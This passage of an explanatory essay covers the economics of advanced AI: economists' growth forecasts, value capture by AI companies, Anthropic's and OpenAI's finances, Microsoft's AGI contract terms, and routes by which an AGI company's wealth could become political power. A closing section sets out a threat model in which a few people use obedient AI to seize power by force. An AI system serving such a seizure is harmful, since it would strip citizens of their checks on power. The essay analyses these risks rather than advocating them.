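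One extra percentage point of annual growth adds up over time. The economists forecast that with rapid AI progress, the economy would reach $54.7 trillion in 2050, 25% more than the $43.7 trillion they otherwise expect. But the median household's income would be only about 7% higher, at $100,000 instead of roughly $93,000. Labour's share of income, now about 55%, would fall to 45%, compared with the 50% they otherwise expect. So even economists who expect nothing like explosive growth think owners would gain much more from rapid AI progress than typical households would.

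Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid AI progress would leave about 10 million fewer people in the labour force by 2050. They get this number by comparing economists' forecasts for the rapid and slow scenarios. The difference isn't quite a measure of AI's effect, because the scenarios could differ in other ways.

Economists and the public disagree much more about policy than about growth. Both groups favour retraining displaced workers (72% of economists and 79% of the public). Among the public, 57% support a guaranteed government job for anyone who wants one, compared with only 14% of economists. A universal basic income of $1,000 a month has the support of 48% of the public and 37% of economists. Economists expected this income to leave growth unchanged and lower labour force participation by two percentage points.

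### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues found the opposite among the economists they studied. About 84% of the total spread in forecasts of growth to 2030 came from individual economists' own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about growth within the same scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario was likely.

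Disagreement about AI's pace looks unimportant in this result largely because these economists think its pace has little effect on growth. A quarter of them gave rapid AI a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid AI adds one percentage point to growth, an economist at 20% should expect only 0.13 points more growth than one at 6.7%. If it raised growth from 2.5% to 30%, the same gap would put their forecasts almost 3.7 points apart.

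The versions of the results differ only slightly. The Chicago Fed now dates *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* to May 2026 and the cover says March, but the main results are the same. The abstract gives experts' growth forecast for the rapid scenario as "around 4%", slightly above the economists' own 3.5%. A launch summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) attributed 5.2% of the spread to disagreement about AI's abilities. The paper's figure is 5.1%, and nearly all of that is individual economists' uncertainty about which scenario will happen, so the summary overstated how much economists disagree with each other about AI.

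### What a forecast with an "if" can show

People can expect slow growth because they doubt that AI will become very capable, or doubt that very capable AI would change the economy much. Conditional forecasts separate these two doubts. The survey shows fairly clearly that most of the economists hold the second, so a better AI model next year may not change their minds about growth.

Conditional forecasts can't show that the economists are right, and most of these forecasts will never be tested. If AI makes moderate progress by 2030, nobody will find out whether the forecasts for rapid progress were accurate. The scenarios also stop in 2030, while the forecasts run to 2050. Two economists who both accept the rapid scenario may imagine very different AI in 2045, and any resulting difference in their forecasts would be counted as a disagreement about economics.

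Bayesian Investor, a blogger who was one of the superforecasters, made a similar complaint in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). In a nearly identical survey, the blogger had given rapid AI a 49% chance and predicted growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. That would make the economy about 258 times as large, compared with 1.6 times at 2.5% a year. The blogger suspects that many participants pictured AI advancing quickly until 2030 and then stopping, which would let them avoid strange predictions about later years.

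The blogger also doubts that anyone can separate what AI can do from how fast companies adopt it. Past technologies spread slowly because existing companies had to reorganise around them. If AI can run a company, new companies staffed mostly by AI could take customers from those that are slow to adopt it. This is a strong objection to using electricity as a guide to how fast AI will spread, though a new company would still have to get permits, build factories and win customers' trust.

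The people who took part may also be unrepresentative. Karger and colleagues listed 2,209 people at AI companies, but only 30 completed the survey. The blogger wonders whether those who expected the least from AI were the most willing to spend eight hours on the survey. This is a guess, but it's hard to rule out with so few responses. The economists who took part were also younger and less cited than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. Adjusting for experience and location made little difference to the results.

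Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey's charts of past growth may have pulled people's forecasts closer to past growth rates. It is hard to say how much of a mistake that would be, because history is a good guide unless AGI breaks from it, and the forecasts are meant to help answer whether it will.

### Wrong about AI, right about growth

Forecasters' recent record gives reason to distrust some of these numbers more than others. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with people's predictions, including his own, which were more bullish than most.

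| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Around 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rate by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
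| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | No (most forecasters) | No |

Forecasters were badly wrong about what AI could do and somewhat underestimated revenue, but most were right about the economy. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most, so the 13% chance they gave the rapid scenario deserves less trust than their record in other subjects would suggest.

Some forecasts of AI progress were close, and others were too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at forecasts for the end of 2025 and found that the median was close on four of five tests. The median was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, at 40% against an actual 40.7%, and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress published in 2025, predicted that AI's abilities would improve faster than they did. In *Grading AI 2027's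 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace, and later about 75%.

Correcting the economists' view of AI would barely change their growth forecasts. If they raised the probability of rapid AI progress from 14% to 50% and kept their forecasts for each scenario, their growth forecast for the late 2040s would rise from 2.5% to only about 2.9%. In February 2026, another Forecasting Research Institute panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the survey's participants did, but its economic forecasts were similar.

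*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that expectations of AI's overall impact had risen further by May. Yet in a later survey by the institute, about 80% of each group still thought the world at the end of 2030 would look much like that of 2026. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) contrasts this with the view of Anthropic's Jack Clark that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by then under singularity-like conditions.

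Some economists who are very optimistic about AI still expect growth far below 30%. Moll and Imas (2026) write in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, but they call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4% to 5% is a more reasonable expectation. Amodei has suggested 10% to 15%. We can't use Todd's scoring to judge which of them is right, because forecasts about AI's abilities have been wrong in a way that forecasts about growth so far haven't.

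### Output, productivity and jobs

The American economy is growing at an ordinary pace. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that third-quarter output was revised upward and that the macroeconomists surveyed expect growth to continue. Their most common guess for the start of the next recession was 2029 or later, and they thought the most likely cause would be a collapse in AI spending.

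AI already affects the economy through investment. The largest cloud companies plan to invest $500 billion more than they did in 2026, which is about 1.7% of a $30 trillion economy. Apart from the value of imported chips, building a data centre adds to output straight away, even if the AI inside it turns out to be useless. Faster growth in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that AI was making anyone more productive.

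Productivity is a better measure, and AI has had little effect on it so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. Most companies still use AI lightly or not at all. AI's clearest effect so far is on prices. Data centres have made memory chips and some other goods scarce enough to raise overall inflation. Most of this analysis dates from June 2026, before the latest models.

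AI's effects on jobs also look small and somewhat mixed so far. Carollo and colleagues find some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but think most of the transition is probably still ahead. A study described by Karger and colleagues found that in the sectors most exposed to AI, employment has lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages haven't fallen. Even with rapid AI progress, the economists in the survey expected unemployment of only 6% in 2050, compared with 5% under the progress they themselves expected. The AI experts expected 8%.

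Layoffs that companies attribute to AI are a poor measure of its effect on jobs. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, since that sounds better to investors than weak sales. Companies also don't announce it when they hire fewer graduates because of AI. Karger and colleagues cite an American study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall, but the fall wasn't linked to whether companies had adopted AI, so it may have had another cause. Unemployment figures can miss displaced workers too, because people who stop looking for a job don't count as unemployed.

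Today's growth data can rule out explosive growth so far, but they can't distinguish Acemoglu's tiny estimate from a gain several times as large. If annual growth normally varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the typical error in an average over *n* years is 1.5/√*n* points. Economists would then need 36 years of data for a lasting rise of half a point to reach twice that error, but only one year for a rise of three points. Studies of particular companies and occupations should detect AI's effects earlier, though it's hard to combine their results into a figure for the whole economy.

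### Looking for weak links in research

Research is a good place to look for weak links. Carollo and colleagues write that AI tools already appear to be speeding up research and development. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey results, reports that the economists agreed AI had the most potential to raise growth by speeding up research. It would be useful to measure how often AI agents finish each kind of research task without help.

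Suppose half the work on a project is monitoring experiments, where agents succeed 80% of the time, and half is writing difficult code, where they succeed 20% of the time. If each success saves all the time a person would have spent on the task, people still have to do 50% of the work, so the project can go at most twice as fast. Perfect monitoring would raise that limit to only 2.5 times. If agents became as good at the code as they are at monitoring, the project could go five times as fast.

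An average success rate of 50% would hide this difference. To show whether weak links last, AI developers would have to report the hardest tasks separately and repeat the tests every few months. They would also have to test work that researchers may prefer to keep for themselves, such as deciding what to study.

Physical experiments could be a harder bottleneck to remove, because AI may suggest hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them.

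A backlog can be useful. If a laboratory can run ten experiments a month, it will probably learn more by choosing them from 40 good ideas than from 15, though the longer list could also just contain more mediocre ideas. Either way, the laboratory still runs ten experiments a month until somebody builds more laboratories or automates them. Capable laboratory robots could clear the backlog quickly in some fields, but a study of ageing in mice would still have to wait for the mice to age.

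### What would separate the two camps

Growth figures will be among the last evidence to arrive. The table lists some observations that could come sooner, with rough dates.

| Observation | Favours explosive growth | Favours lasting bottlenecks | When it could be informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The research tasks agents do worst | Catch up with the rest | Stay far behind while other tasks approach 100% | 2027 to 2028 |
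| Share of business income going to computing as AI gets cheaper | Rises | Falls, as it did with ordinary computers | Late 2020s |
| Productivity outside AI and data-centre construction | Speeds up by several points a year | Speeds up by a point or less | Early 2030s |
| Growth once AI outdoes people at most work | Passes 10% and keeps rising | Stays around 3% to 5% | Mid-2030s, if AI gets there by 2030 |

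The share of income going to computing is probably the most useful of these, because it is direct evidence about σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti made this argument for ordinary computers. Today's boom in data-centre investment doesn't yet count as such evidence, since companies are making much of it in the hope of future customers.

The growth test works only if AI reaches the required level. If robots still can't work in an unfamiliar house in 2030, low growth would not be evidence about an economy in which they can. Even if AI does reach that level, growth of 5% in 2035 would fit both Moll and Imas's forecast and an early stage of the slow acceleration in Jones and Tonetti's model.

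EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a bet on whether American GDP per person will rise by at least 15% in one year by the end of 2033. The rise is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession wouldn't count. The economist Arnold Kling reads the odds as four to one against, which would be fair if the chance were 20%. Growth that fast, even for one year, would be very hard to reconcile with lasting bottlenecks. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2033, people who expect explosive growth within a few years will have been wrong, but this wouldn't refute Erdil and Besiroglu, whose forecast runs to the end of the century.

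## How much of AGI's value its owner could keep

The dispute over growth is about how much AGI would add to the economy. Its owner's earnings would also depend on value capture, the part of a technology's economic benefit that its seller keeps as profit. Either amount can be large while the other is small. Jonas Salk never patented his polio vaccine, which spared huge numbers of people from paralysis. A trading firm whose AI reads the news slightly faster than anyone else's can take billions from slower traders while adding almost nothing to output.

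### What past innovators kept

In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business had kept about 2.2% of the value they created since the Second World War. He compared productivity with prices and profits. If an invention makes a product $10 cheaper to produce and the price falls by $9.30, the seller keeps 70 cents, or 7%. That was roughly his estimate for new inventions, as NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* explains. Innovators' extra profits then shrink by about 20% a year as rivals catch up, while customers go on benefiting. If the benefit lasts forever and people discount future gains at 9% a year, the innovator's share is

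7% × 9 / (9 + 20) ≈ 2.2%.

Nordhaus used this estimate to question share prices in the dot-com boom. In his example, productivity growth in the "new economy" jumps from 5% to 15% a year. If its entrepreneurs could keep 90% of the gain, their companies would be worth $6 trillion more, close to the amount such companies gained in value between 1995 and 2000. If they kept 2.2%, the increase would be only about $150 billion. So investors could have been right about the internet's importance and still paid far too much for the shares.

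An average across the whole economy may be a poor guide to AGI. By the same formula, an owner that kept half the value at first would keep 16% overall, or 32% if its profits shrank by only 5% a year. If it kept half for six months and nothing afterwards, it would keep about 2% overall.

### Why AGI's owner might keep more

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the market for the most capable AI models tends towards natural monopoly. Training a model is expensive and answering a question with it is cheap, so the company with the most customers can have the lowest cost per customer. It also collects more data from its users, which may help it improve its model and attract more of them. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to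 Governing Artificial Intelligence*, add that a few companies already dominate parts of the AI supply chain.

A chip shortage could also protect a leader, because a company that has already secured a lot of computing power can serve customers its rivals have to turn away. It also pays less for that computing power. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, writes that Anthropic reported that computing bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than computing from its multi-year deals.

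AI that improves itself might make a short lead more valuable. If AI research became five times as fast for everyone, a company six months ahead would lead by two and a half years of progress at today's pace, and customers might pay a lot to avoid using a model that far behind.

The owner could also keep its best model for its own use instead of selling access. A rival's slightly weaker model limits what the owner can charge for access, and the advantage disappears when the rival catches up. But if the owner uses the model to invent a drug, it can patent the drug and keep charging for it long after the model is obsolete. LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* describes a related danger, that a cloud company with its own models and applications could favour them over those of its competitors.

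In-house use has limits, because an AI company would need laboratories, clinical trials and years of waiting to make money from drugs. Selling access brings in cash right away, and a company that needs money for its next model may not be able to wait. But a company with AGI could enter many businesses at once, and some, such as software and financial trading, need few laboratories.

### Rivals six months behind

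Goldstein and Salib argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) that training costs won't keep competitors out. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better one for just over $5 million, not counting the research that made this possible. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $125 million in two years.

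Followers also benefit because each further improvement in a model takes a much larger increase in computing power, so a company can get close to the best model for a fraction of the cost. Suppose a model's prediction error is inversely proportional to the 0.05th power of the computing used to train it. A rival that used a tenth of the computing would then have an error only about 12% larger.

Goldstein and Salib compare training costs with the size of the market, using rough figures of $1 billion to train GPT-5, $5 billion to run OpenAI's models and $13 billion of revenue in 2025. If a second company trained its own model and took half the customers, the total cost of serving the market would rise from $6 billion to $7 billion. The extra $1 billion is wasteful, but the revenue easily covers it. They also think user data matters less than it used to, because developers now improve models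 largely by having them practise on problems with checkable answers.

To show how competition could limit AI companies' profits, Goldstein and Salib imagine a world economy that grows by 10% a year and reaches $672 trillion by 2045. Four AI companies have automated about 6% of it, and each has $10 trillion in revenue. But competition holds their profit margins to 1%, about the same as an American grocery store's, so each makes $100 billion a year in profit, no more than today's most profitable technology companies. Together, the four keep about 0.06% of the world's output.

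Goldstein and Salib offer this as one possible future, and the result depends heavily on the 1% margin. With a 15% margin, each company would earn $1.5 trillion instead of $100 billion. A 1% margin also seems hard to sustain because AI companies, unlike grocers, have to develop a better product every six months. If investors expected such poor returns, fewer companies would train new models, and those that remained could raise their prices. Goldstein and Salib themselves argue that innovators need some market power to make their investment worthwhile.

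They also point out that models differ, with some customers preferring Claude's personality and others ChatGPT's. These differences make a monopoly less likely but also help each company charge more than its costs, since a customer who prefers one model won't leave over a small difference in price. A business that has built its software around one company's agents may be even slower to switch.

So far the evidence points to competition, but it doesn't show that profits must be tiny. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* notes that lasting market power in AI hasn't appeared, despite years of predictions. But customers pay Anthropic billions of dollars a month even though they could download a decent model for free. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters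 of 2026, while all other factors increased it by about $6 billion.

### Suppliers with fewer rivals

Even if AI companies can charge high prices, their suppliers may take much of the money. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration along the AI supply chain in July 2026 with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each supplier's percentage market share and adds the results. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and a market with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. The last column of the table gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce each score.

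| Part of the supply chain | Largest share | Index | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% for the top three | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory chips | 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

The score for AI models is probably too low. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to many companies' models, so it mostly reflects people who can easily switch between models. It leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter, but they are cheap, so their share of spending is probably much smaller.

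A supplier's power to take AI companies' profits also depends on its share of their costs. If chips make up half the cost of running a model, a 20% rise in chip prices makes the model 10% more expensive to run. China produces about 99% of the world's gallium, a metal used in chips, but gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a large rise in its price would barely make chips more expensive. China could do far more damage by refusing to sell it.

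Nvidia is therefore the supplier best placed to take a large share. By Akimitsu's figures, it supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. Goldstein and Salib, who leave chips out of their main argument, note that Nvidia's margins remain high but that Google, AMD and Intel are trying to take some of its business. If these rivals succeed, more of the gain will go to AI companies or their customers.

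### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic's amended prospectus shows a company that is growing very fast and roughly breaking even. The table uses the figures Nolan reports.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
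| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin leaves out pay in shares and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Anthropic's third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion was much larger than its operating loss, but most of it was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that convert into its shares. The operating loss is a better measure of the business. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes it to computing bought at short notice, which cost the equivalent of 29% of revenue.

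Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. The commitments could be very valuable if demand keeps growing, because Anthropic will have computing that its rivals can't get. If customers move to cheaper models, Anthropic will still owe the money. The spending is also much larger than the training costs in Goldstein and Salib's example, although much of the computing will serve customers rather than train models.

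OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so its finances are harder to judge. Todd put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at about $100 billion a year by July 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $46 billion in the second quarter and $68 billion in the third, so OpenAI's was probably between $32 billion and $54 billion in July.

Much of OpenAI's revenue goes to Microsoft. Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, reports that Microsoft's revenue from its arrangements with OpenAI was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026. Microsoft then received about $10 billion in a single quarter, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). At July's pace, OpenAI's customers were paying it between $8 billion and $13.5 billion a quarter, so Microsoft may have received most of that amount. Microsoft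 pays for data centres and chips out of its share and doesn't disclose how much is profit.

### One per cent of the world's wages

The world economy produces about $110 trillion a year. If workers receive half of that, world labour income is about $55 trillion. An AI company with revenue equal to 1% of labour income would take in $550 billion a year, about eight times Anthropic's annual pace in the third quarter. At 10%, it would take in $5.5 trillion, about 81 times Anthropic's pace. If the company had Anthropic's adjusted margin of 15%, its yearly profit would be about $83 billion in the first case and $825 billion in the second.

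The same revenue could come from very different amounts of automation, depending on how cheaply AI does the work.

| Share of paid work AI does | AI's price compared with wages | AI company's revenue | What employers save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | $550 billion | $5.0 trillion |
| 50% | 2% | $550 billion | $27 trillion |
| 10% | 100% | $5.5 trillion | Nothing |
| 50% | 20% | $5.5 trillion | $22 trillion |

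The second row is roughly what people who expect strong competition have in mind. Half of all paid work is automated, but the seller earns no more than in the first row. In the third row, AI does only a tenth of the work, but its owner charges as much as the workers did. The money employers save starts out as wages that workers lose, so it isn't the same as the economy's gain, which depends on what those workers do next and on what the AI makes possible that people couldn't do.

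Judging by Anthropic's share price, investors seem to be betting on something like the 1% case. The offering price of $83 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). For investors to earn 5% a year on that valuation, Anthropic would eventually need about $75 billion in annual profit. At a 15% margin, that would take $500 billion in revenue, or about 0.9% of world labour income.

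### How Microsoft's contracts defined AGI

For several years, OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, its largest investor, let Microsoft use OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's board, which answered to a nonprofit, would decide when that had happened, so it could end Microsoft's access by declaring that a model qualified as AGI.

According to press reports in December 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in 2023 on a more concrete test: OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit, the most its earliest investors could collect.

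This definition is strange because it measures how much value a company keeps instead of what its machines can do. In the future Goldstein and Salib imagine, each company has automated more than 1% of the world economy and would still need a full year to earn $100 billion. With thinner margins, a company could have machines that outperform people at almost everything and never reach the threshold, while a company with an addictive chatbot and no competitors might reach it easily. The definition makes more sense as a way to protect Microsoft, which would keep its access until OpenAI could pay the early investors in full.

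| Terms agreed | Who decides that OpenAI has AGI | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI's board, reportedly with a $100 billion profit test from 2023 | Microsoft gets no rights to the new technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an independent panel of experts checks | OpenAI stops sharing revenue with Microsoft, which keeps its rights to models and products until 2032 |
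| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing changes |

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, but two months later they agreed to new terms that made it irrelevant. According to OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) and the research firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause had ended.

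Microsoft also stopped giving OpenAI a share of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models through its cloud service. That share had been 20%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

The new terms are much easier to enforce because they depend on a date, which a court can establish more easily than whether a machine has general intelligence. They also limit how much Microsoft can collect through the contract if AGI proves enormously valuable. Microsoft would still benefit as a shareholder, with about 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring.

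### Is AGI mainly a story for investors?

Some sceptics think companies talk about AGI mainly to raise money, an accusation OpenAI's critics made in 2019. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that might own the most valuable technology in history can justify almost any share price, and nobody can disprove its case for years. Before Anthropic's listing, Dario Amodei told investors in a video that AI could bring "an age of miracles", though he also said the company needed to manage the risks carefully. The listing was the largest ever, ahead of SpaceX's in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

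The Microsoft contracts give the sceptics some support. OpenAI and Microsoft knew more about OpenAI's technology than almost anyone, and when they had to decide who would be paid, they reportedly first defined AGI as a sum of money and then stopped using it as a criterion. But people who believed AGI was close would also have had a good reason to drop the AGI clause. If OpenAI might declare AGI within a few years, both companies would want to avoid a lawsuit over what the term meant.

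Other evidence suggests that talk of AGI isn't only for investors. OpenAI's founders were talking about AGI in 2015, when OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shares to sell. Anthropic has made commitments that could ruin it if demand stops growing, which would be reckless if its leaders privately expected AI to stall. The leaders of both companies could still be sincere and wrong, since optimists are the most likely to found such companies and raise money for them.

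Investors in Anthropic don't have to believe in AGI. The $500 billion in revenue that would roughly justify its offering price is not much more than Google's revenue, which passed $400 billion a year without AGI. Anthropic could get there by selling very good software to a large part of the world's businesses, if its rivals don't force it to pass most of the savings on to customers.

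## How an AGI company's wealth could become political power

Wealth alone doesn't put a company beyond anyone's control. Google is one of the world's richest companies, and governments still tax, sue and fine it. People who worry about power concentration, where a few people or organisations gain power that others can no longer check, think AGI might be different. Its owner could outgrow everyone else, buy laws that protect its profits, or use machines to take power by force. Citizens could also lose influence without anyone intending it, because nobody needed their work.

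### Outgrowing everyone else

Suppose an AI company produces 1% of the world's output, about $1.1 trillion a year, and grows by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. Everyone else starts out 99 times as large, so the company catches up after

ln 99 / ln(1.30 / 1.03) ≈ 20 years.

After ten years, the company would produce about 9% of world output, a larger share than any country has today except the United States and China.

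Machines that build more machines could produce growth this fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives an example in which automated factories could double in number every two years if they built only more factories. If three-quarters of them build factories and the rest make other goods, their number grows by about 32% a year.

An AGI company can outgrow the rest of the economy only if it keeps the growth to itself. If it sells AI and robots to everyone, its customers grow faster too. Rivals can copy its factories, and suppliers of land, electricity and chips can raise their prices. A tax that took half of what the company would have reinvested would roughly halve its growth.

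| Company's growth | Everyone else's growth | Years until the company matches everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 20 |
| 30% | 10% | 28 |
| 15% | 3% | 42 |
| 30% | 20% | 57 |
| 30% | 30% | Never |

Even a small difference in growth matters if it lasts. If the American economy had grown by 1.5% a year from 1950 to 2020 instead of about 3%, it would have ended up a little over a third of its actual size. MacAskill and Moorhouse say it would have been roughly as large as Germany's, but it would have been closer to twice the size of Germany's.

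When growth keeps accelerating, a company's lead can widen even if its rivals follow the same growth path. Suppose every company grows by 10% in its first year, 20% in its second, 40% in its third and 80% in its fourth, and one company starts a year early. It is 10% larger than its rivals when they start, 20% larger a year later, then 40% and 80% larger in the following two years. If growth were steady, its percentage lead would stay the same.

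MacAskill and Moorhouse give a more extreme example, in which an economy's size at time *t* is e^(*t*²). An economy that is one unit of time ahead is then larger by a factor of

e^((*t* + 1)² − *t*²) = e^(2*t* + 1),

which is about 20 at *t* = 1 and almost 150 at *t* = 2. The rivals never fall further behind in time. They would have to shorten the gap to stop the leader from pulling away, which they might manage, since copying an invention usually takes less time than making it.

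A leading AGI company could also try to make its advantage permanent before others caught up. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it might secure scarce minerals and sites for power stations, or file patents on an enormous scale. This would work only as long as governments enforced the contracts and patents.

### Buying the rules

A company could use its profits to influence a large country long before it was as rich as one. Akimitsu describes a 2017 argument by the economist Luigi Zingales that market power gives a company the means and the motive to gain political power. The company can then use its political power to protect its market power, and the profits pay for more influence.

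Suppose a new licensing rule costs every AI developer $2 billion a year. A company whose revenue equals 1% of the world's wages could easily afford this out of the $83 billion yearly profit calculated earlier. It might even gain if the rule drove smaller rivals out of business. A rule sincerely meant to improve safety could have the same effect, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a large company supports such a rule out of caution or self-interest.

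The loop breaks if rivals compete the profits away or if spending money doesn't change the law. Other rich interests can also push in the opposite direction. Democratic reform may not be enough to break the loop, because people with money can respond by spending more on informal influence. Akimitsu cites a formal model of this by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson.

Akimitsu's measurements suggest that the loop is a bigger danger among suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines than among AI model developers, which still have many competitors. That could change if one developer automated AI research well before the others.

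### When nobody needs workers

Governments and companies treat people reasonably well partly because they depend on them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, employees got him back by threatening to leave. If AI had been doing their research, the board could have let them leave. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarises a broader version of this argument, in which strikes, consumer choice and even voting become weaker checks on power as AI replaces human labour and thought.

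Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this problem the "intelligence curse". Some governments that live off oil neglect their citizens, because the oil money arrives whether or not the citizens are educated and healthy. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that live off AI to have similarly little reason to invest in people.

Norway has a lot of oil and still treats its citizens well, probably because it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. Most pensioners can't go on strike, yet rich democracies spend enormous sums on them because they vote. So people can keep their influence without working, as long as elections still decide who governs. The worry is that people could lose their economic leverage and then have no way to defend their votes.

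In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation would let inequality grow in a way it hasn't before. Until now, when the rich built more machines, the machines needed workers, so wages rose and the return on further machines fell. If machines can do all the work, the return no longer has to fall, and people who start with little capital can't catch up by earning wages.

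Suppose one family has ten times as much wealth as another, and both earn 10% a year on it. If the richer family reinvests 80% of its income and the poorer one 20%, the richer family has about 174 times as much after 50 years.

One reply is that people may keep paying for human services, as noted earlier, so wages wouldn't disappear. Rich families also divide their fortunes among heirs, give money away and make bad investments. These are good reasons to doubt that the gap would widen as smoothly as in the example, but it could still become large.

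Giving everybody shares in an AI company would spread its wealth more than its power. Anthropic's public shareholders, for example, can decide a vote only if its founders are divided. Someone with no wage who lived comfortably on dividends would still depend on the decisions of the company's founders and directors.

Power could become concentrated without anyone planning it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, classify power concentration as a systemic risk, meaning one that can arise from many people's separate decisions. For example, each employer might have a good reason to replace its own staff with AI.

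### Taking power by force

A small group that controlled the most capable AI might also take power directly, whether or not it was rich. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this danger in general terms and refer readers to work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. If machines did their work and obeyed a few people, that check would disappear. Those people might work for the company that built the machines, or they could be politicians already in office or a foreign enemy.

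This route depends on governments handing much of their armed forces and administration to AI, and on a few people being able to control those systems without anyone stopping them. Governments have an interest in preventing such control, unless the people seeking it run the government.

A nonprofit or a government laboratory with the same AI could pose this danger too, so changing who receives AGI's profits wouldn't remove it. The danger depends more on how many people have to agree before the AI acts, and on whether outsiders can check what it will obey.

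### Why wealth might not become power

A company owns things only because courts and police protect its property, and governments can tax the company, break it up or take it over. The British East India Company shows both how a company can turn wealth into political power and how a government can end that power. It used the profits of trade to build an army and ruled much of India for about a century, but Parliament gradually restricted it, and in 1858 the British government took over its territories. An AI company's data centres would be much easier to take over than a subcontinent, because they stand in known places and need a constant supply of electricity, although a government that relied on them to run its army might hesitate to seize them.

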